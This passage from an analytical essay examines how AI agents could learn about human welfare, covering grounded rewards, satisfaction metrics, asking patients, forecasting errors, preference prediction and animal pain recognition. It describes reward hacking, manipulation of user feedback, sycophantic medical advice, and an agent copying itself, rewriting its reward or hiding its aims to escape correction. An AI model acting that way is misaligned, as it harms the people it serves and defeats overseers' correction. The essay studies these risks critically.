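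Railton adds that this learning has to begin with trust. An infant that refused to rely on its senses or on other people until it had proof that they were reliable would never get feedback. Infants therefore trust both by default and become more selective as they discover errors. An agent learning about someone's welfare also has to start with trust, because it cannot find out which smiles are polite until it has treated some smiles as signs of pleasure.

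Railton also cites evidence that three- and four-year-olds in a range of cultures resist an authority's rule if they think it causes undue harm or is unfair, and that they give the harm or unfairness as their reason. He concludes that general learning abilities can produce sensitivity to ethical concerns, and that an artificial agent could acquire this sensitivity without human feelings. But he requires the agent to give weight to other people's goals for their own sake when it evaluates its plans. Prediction errors do not make the agent do this, just as knowing that a partner was hungry gave Yoshida and Man's agents little motive to help.

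Railton answers that cooperation is part of intelligence, because people learn most of what they know from communities whose members inform and trust one another. A manipulator can exploit such a community but could not build one. This argument is plausible for people, who depend on each other, but it gives less reason to expect a machine to care about others if it can learn by itself or from copies of itself.

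An agent also needs a standard of error other than people's approval. In the Future of Life Institute's *Peter Railton on Moral Learning and Metaethics in AI Systems* (2020), Railton says that ethics for AI cannot be a matter of sampling opinion. Average opinion was very different two or three centuries ago, and in some ways worse, so today's opinion may need correcting too. An agent that learned only to predict approval would have no errors left to learn from once its predictions were perfect, even if people approved of something that harmed them.

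### Learning from signs of distress

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) propose that AI should learn mainly from the consequences of its own actions. They object that human experts usually judge an AI's answer before anyone has acted on it, so the AI cannot discover a strategy that the experts undervalue. For example, an expert might judge a cake recipe without tasting the cake. Silver and Sutton prefer "grounded" rewards, which are based on what happens afterwards, such as whether the user found the cake tasty, how tired they were after exercising or how much their headache hurt.

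Silver and Sutton suggest learning at two levels. If a user asks to become fitter, the system rewards the agent for some combination of heart rate, sleep and steps taken, and adjusts that combination based on how satisfied the user reports being. If the user sleeps longer but becomes less satisfied, for example, sleep may get less weight. They add that an agent could recognize when its behaviour causes concern, dissatisfaction or distress, and adapt. They expect such feedback to gradually correct many badly chosen rewards, though they say there is no guarantee of perfect alignment.

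An advantage of the proposal is that nobody has to write down a complete theory of welfare beforehand. Distress can also reveal harms that no designer thought of. But the proposal uses distress both as evidence of what is bad for people and as part of what the agent is trained to reduce.

Byrnes criticizes this second use in a 2025 reply, *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. An agent rewarded for the steps on a fitness tracker could attach the tracker to a paint-shaking machine. An agent rewarded for the user's sleep could drug the user. An agent whose reward depends on signs of happiness and distress can gain by forcing or altering people to show more happiness and less distress, and it could do this while understanding that they hated it.

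Byrnes thinks the second level does not help. If the system can combine a hundred signals in any proportions, but every combination rewards some dangerous behaviour, even a clever method for choosing among them will choose a dangerous one. User feedback cannot serve as an independent check either, because the agent can also gain by manipulating it.

He also objects that correction may come too late. An agent chooses a plan by its learned estimate of how good the plan is, and the actual reward can correct the estimate only after the agent has acted. If the agent has by then copied itself to another computer or rewritten its own reward, the correction may never take effect. Engineers now deal with bad behaviour by switching an agent off, changing its training and trying again. An agent that plans well enough could anticipate this and hide its aims.

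Byrnes's examples show that the proposal is incomplete, but not that every combination of signals is dangerous. He thinks a safe reward probably exists, though nobody has found one. He also limits his argument to powerful agents that get nearly all their motives from reinforcement learning, and thinks language models inherit much of their kindness from human text. Silver and Sutton disagree with him largely about timing. They rely on people noticing and correcting a bad reward while they still can, but Byrnes expects a capable agent to prevent this.

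### When satisfaction becomes the target

Reported satisfaction can be good evidence of welfare until an agent is rewarded for producing those reports. Suppose an agent has four ways to respond to someone's painful knee.

| Response | Change in reported satisfaction | Change in welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Give a mild painkiller | +3 | +3 |
| Find and treat the cause | +5 | +5 |
| Falsely say that the knee will heal by itself | +6 | −2 |
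| Pressure the person into giving a top rating | +9 | −6 |

While the agent knows only the first two responses, satisfaction tracks welfare perfectly. If the agent maximizes satisfaction, it will choose the last response once it discovers the others, and that response is the worst for the person. Satisfaction matched welfare only for a narrow range of actions, and the agent has a reason to look outside that range.

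An agent that cared about welfare and treated ratings only as evidence would gain nothing by forcing a rating, because it would know that a rating given under pressure is not evidence about the knee. Training an agent to have that aim is difficult because a grader can usually score the rating but not the welfare behind it. Models get rewarded for pleasing their graders for the same reason.

The problem also occurs in milder forms, without threats. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026) tested AI advice in 112 eldercare cases where one option was worse for the patient. It compared how often models had switched their advice by the fifth turn when the speaker was neutral and when the speaker preferred the worse option. The effect of this preference did not clearly differ between speakers who were patients and those who were caregivers. A good adviser should sometimes change its mind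 when it learns what a patient wants, but one that recommends inferior care just because someone prefers it is no longer looking after the patient. If it then asked whether the patient was happy with the advice, it would probably hear yes and conclude that it had advised well.

### Mistakes that experience does not correct

An agent that keeps learning while it acts has an advantage over one whose training has ended, because each unfamiliar situation it enters becomes part of its experience. If it plays music to a person with a headache and they wince, it will know not to do so the next time. It should therefore make most of its errors when a situation is new to it.

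This protection fails if a first mistake is irreversible. An agent that gives someone a fatal dose of a drug cannot use what it learns to help that person. The protection also fails if an action permanently changes what the person wants, because the reactions the agent then observes come from someone with different preferences.

It also fails for situations the agent deliberately avoids. Suppose the assistant opens a bedroom window once, on a noisy night, and the person complains. If it concludes that they dislike open windows and never opens one again, it will not discover that they enjoy a breeze on quiet nights. If it had instead concluded that they always like the window open, it would soon have heard another complaint. Excessive caution can therefore last much longer than excessive optimism. But avoidance is sometimes right. Many people refuse to try an addictive drug because they know,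 without trying it, that it would change what they want.

*Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) points out that every action based on an expectation is also an experiment, since its outcome may contradict the expectation. When an agent acts on a theory of someone's welfare, that person is the subject of the experiment, so it is often better to ask them first.

### What an answer is worth

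Suppose a new treatment has a 70% chance of improving a patient's welfare by 10 and a 30% chance of reducing it by 40. Asking the patient takes time and causes worry, which together count as a loss of 1. In the last row, the agent asks, gets a reliable answer and follows it.

| Choice | If the treatment suits the patient (70%) | If it does not (30%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat | +10 | −40 | −5 |
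| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask first | +9 | −1 | +6 |

If the agent doesn't ask, it should do nothing, even though the treatment would probably help. Asking is worth 6 points more because it lets the agent tell which patients would benefit.

The value falls quickly if answers are unreliable. Suppose an answer is correct with probability r, whether or not the treatment suits the patient. Then

value of asking = 0.7 × r × 10 − 0.3 × (1 − r) × 40 − 1 = 19r − 13

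At 90% reliability this is 4.1, and at 80% it is 2.2. If reliability is below 13/19 (about 68%), the agent does better if it does nothing and doesn't ask.

An agent also has to doubt its theory enough to ask. If it is 99% sure that the treatment suits the patient, it expects 9.9 − 0.4 = 9.5 from treating and only 9.9 − 1 = 8.9 from asking first. It will therefore treat, but if the true chance is 70%, the expected value of treating is −5. With these payoffs, asking seems worthwhile only to an agent that puts the probability between 10% and 97.5%. An overconfident agent can therefore keep a mistaken belief that the person could easily have corrected.

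A short trial may work as well as a question. If the patient can stop a harmful treatment after a tenth of the damage, and the trial does not reduce the benefit to patients the treatment suits, then trying it is worth 7 − 0.3 × 4 = 5.8. That is almost the value of a reliable answer, and the patient does not have to predict anything. But a trial works only if the early effects are reversible and resemble the later ones.

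### When the person cannot know

Someone who has never had a treatment has to predict how it will feel. Psychologists call this affective forecasting, and have found that people often overestimate how strongly and how long events will affect them. In a 1998 study, Daniel Gilbert and colleagues asked junior professors how happy they would be in the years after a decision about tenure, a permanent academic post. The professors expected a refusal to make them much less happy for several years. Former colleagues who had been refused tenure were about as happy as those who had received it.

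Jason Riis and colleagues reported a similar result for serious illness in 2005. They had dialysis patients and healthy people record their moods repeatedly during ordinary life, and found no evidence that the patients were less happy. Healthy people predicted that life on dialysis would be much worse than the patients' records indicated. Gilbert and others explain such errors partly by saying that people tend to think only about the event itself and forget the rest of their lives and their ability to adapt.

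Researchers dispute the size of the error. In 2012 Linda Levine and colleagues argued that some of it comes from the questions, because people asked how happy they will be in general may instead describe how they will feel when thinking about the event. People also don't adapt to everything. Richard Lucas found in long-running surveys that serious disability was followed by lasting falls in life satisfaction. An agent therefore cannot assume that whatever people fear will turn out fine.

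Errors that lean in one direction can reduce the value of asking. Suppose all the patients the treatment would harm refuse it, but fear leads half of those it would help to refuse it too. Asking is then worth 0.7 × 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 2.5 instead of 6. If fear leads everyone to refuse, the answer carries no information and asking is worth −1. Asking additional healthy people would not help, since they tend to share the error.

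The agent can do better by dividing the question between the patient and people who have had the treatment. The patient may not know what life with the treatment is like, but they know how much they mind tiredness or would miss their garden. People who have had the treatment know how tired it made them and whether they could still dig. The agent can combine the two, much as de Font-Reaulx derives the value of a new disease from its familiar effects. This may still fail for transformative experiences, because the treatment may change how much the patient minds those effects.

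### Predicting life satisfaction across countries

An agent can try to predict a person's welfare from what it knows about other people, without asking that person. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 64,000 people from 64 countries who had rated their satisfaction with life in the World Values Survey. The researchers gave four language models a description of each person, including country, income, health, education and sense of freedom, and asked each model to rate that person's life satisfaction from 0 to 10.

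The average errors of the four language models (GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B) ranged from 1.57 to 1.80 points, compared with 1.37 for ordinary statistical regressions. The regressions had an advantage because the researchers fitted them to 80% of the same survey and tested them on the rest. The comparison therefore does not show that the regressions would predict more accurately for a country missing from their data. All four language models are much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so the pattern of their errors is more informative than the size.

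Errors were largest for the people who were least satisfied with their lives, so an agent meant to help people would be most wrong about those who need help most. This is partly because any predictor that guesses near the middle of a scale will be far off at the extremes. The regressions showed the same pattern, but less strongly.

Errors were also larger in poorer countries with less internet access, which contribute less text to the models' training data. After adjustment for individual differences such as income and health, satisfaction in other countries ranged from 2.1 points below the United States to 1.0 point above it. The models mostly placed countries within 0.5 points of the United States. They missed the high satisfaction of people in Mexico and Colombia and the low satisfaction of people in Ethiopia and Zimbabwe. Extra income was also associated with a larger gain in satisfaction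 in less developed countries, but the models predicted almost the same gain everywhere.

Pataranutaporn and colleagues then tested how models extend a new claim. They gave the models invented research papers stating, for instance, that driving a laughing car raises life satisfaction and adopting singing mushrooms lowers it. For activities whose wording fell between these two, such as riding a bicycle that tells funny stories, most of the models gave intermediate predictions. The researchers take this as evidence that models rely on similar wording and lack conceptual understanding. That conclusion seems too strong, because anyone who accepted the papers and knew nothing else about talking vehicles might reason the same way. The gaps between real countries are better evidence of a problem.

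When researchers told Claude 3.5 Haiku that average life satisfaction is typically lower in sub-Saharan Africa, its prediction errors for that region fell substantially, though a gap remained. The correction also changed its predictions for Latin American countries, which the new information did not mention.

### Patients who cannot answer

When a patient is unconscious, doctors often ask a relative what the patient would have wanted. According to *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025), even close relatives are rarely right more than 68% of the time. With the invented payoffs above, an answer that is right 68% of the time would be worth almost nothing.

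*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) describes three models trained on survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether a person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used only demographic facts, another used information likely to be in medical records, and a third also used personal preferences. The best accuracy on people held back from training was 70.6%, and all three models did better than the participants' own partners. Judging that accuracy also requires knowing how common each answer is. If 65% of people want resuscitation, a program that always predicts yes is right 65% of the time.

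Language models have reached similar accuracy on other medical choices. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng found that GPT-4 correctly predicted about 70% of people's choices between treatments after seeing some of their earlier answers. In a separate experiment, accuracy rose from 53% with five earlier answers to 64% with ten, then levelled off. The model did better when the options differed clearly. Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues later pointed out in *CAN AI LEARN PATIENT PREFERENCES?* that these results came from people with similar preferences, so they don't show how well a model can predict the choices of someone unusual.

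People may also accept an AI's judgement about their wishes. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025) reports 86.7% agreement with an agent built to represent people's values in planning future medical care. This is encouraging, but it is easier to agree with an answer one has just seen than to give the same answer independently.

All of these tests used people who could still say what they wanted. *Predicting patient reported outcome measures* points out that illness can change preferences radically, and that once a patient has lost the capacity to decide, no true answer is available to check a prediction against. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* puts the share of patients whose wishes change unpredictably at about 30%. Survivors can say whether they are glad of a treatment, but they judge it with hindsight, and those who died can't be asked. The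 agent therefore can't check its predictions about an unconscious patient.

A correct prediction of what a patient would choose may still reflect the patient's mistaken beliefs. *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences* (Meier, Vilpert and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of older adults in Switzerland, in which those who overestimated the chance of surviving resuscitation were more likely to want it. Some of them might choose differently if they knew the real odds.

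Medical records can also mislead because they often omit the wishes of marginalized patients. In the United States, Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* attributes this to cultural differences and historical mistrust of medicine. A model given only the orders cannot determine whether a patient without one wants more treatment or fears neglect.

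Some researchers hope to solve these problems by training a language model on a single patient's messages and other writing. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* defends this idea and stresses that the best treatment often depends on how the patient would weigh its risks and benefits. A critique, *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, accepts that such a model can be accurate when the person's data bear on the decision. Someone who nursed a parent through dementia may have written a lot that is relevant. But a healthy 30-year-old's messages about football and work may contain almost nothing about life on a ventilator, so the model would still have to extrapolate from general facts about people.

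### Pain in animals

Animals cannot say what they want, but they show pain in their faces and movements. In *Automated recognition of pain in cats* (2022), Feighelstein and colleagues photographed 29 short-haired cats at different times before and after the same operation. They trained one system on whole images and another on the positions of points on the face, such as the corners of the eyes. Both recognized pain with about 72% accuracy.

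The following year, in *Explainable automated pain recognition in cats*, the same group tested both methods on 84 cats of different breeds with various medical conditions. The method based on facial points reached about 77%, and the one based on whole images about 65%. The two studies differed in several ways, so the comparison is rough. But it fits the view that a learner handles varied cases better if it uses relevant features, because a cat's colour and breed affect its picture much more than they affect how pain tightens its face.

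The errors are probably worst for mild or long-lasting pain. Broomé and colleagues, in *Sharing pain* (2022), trained a system on videos of horses in brief, clearly identified pain and applied it to horses with subtle pain from orthopaedic disorders. The training helped, but even experts found the subtle cases hard to label. This limits how well anyone can test the system, since when it disagrees with an expert, the expert may be wrong.

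Researchers have developed separate facial pain scales for mice, cats, horses and other mammals because the signs differ between species. An agent that has learned how pain changes one mammal's face can expect pain to change another's, but it has to learn the details again. An octopus has no comparable facial expression, so an agent would need other evidence, such as whether the animal tends a wound or gives up food to avoid a place where it was injured.
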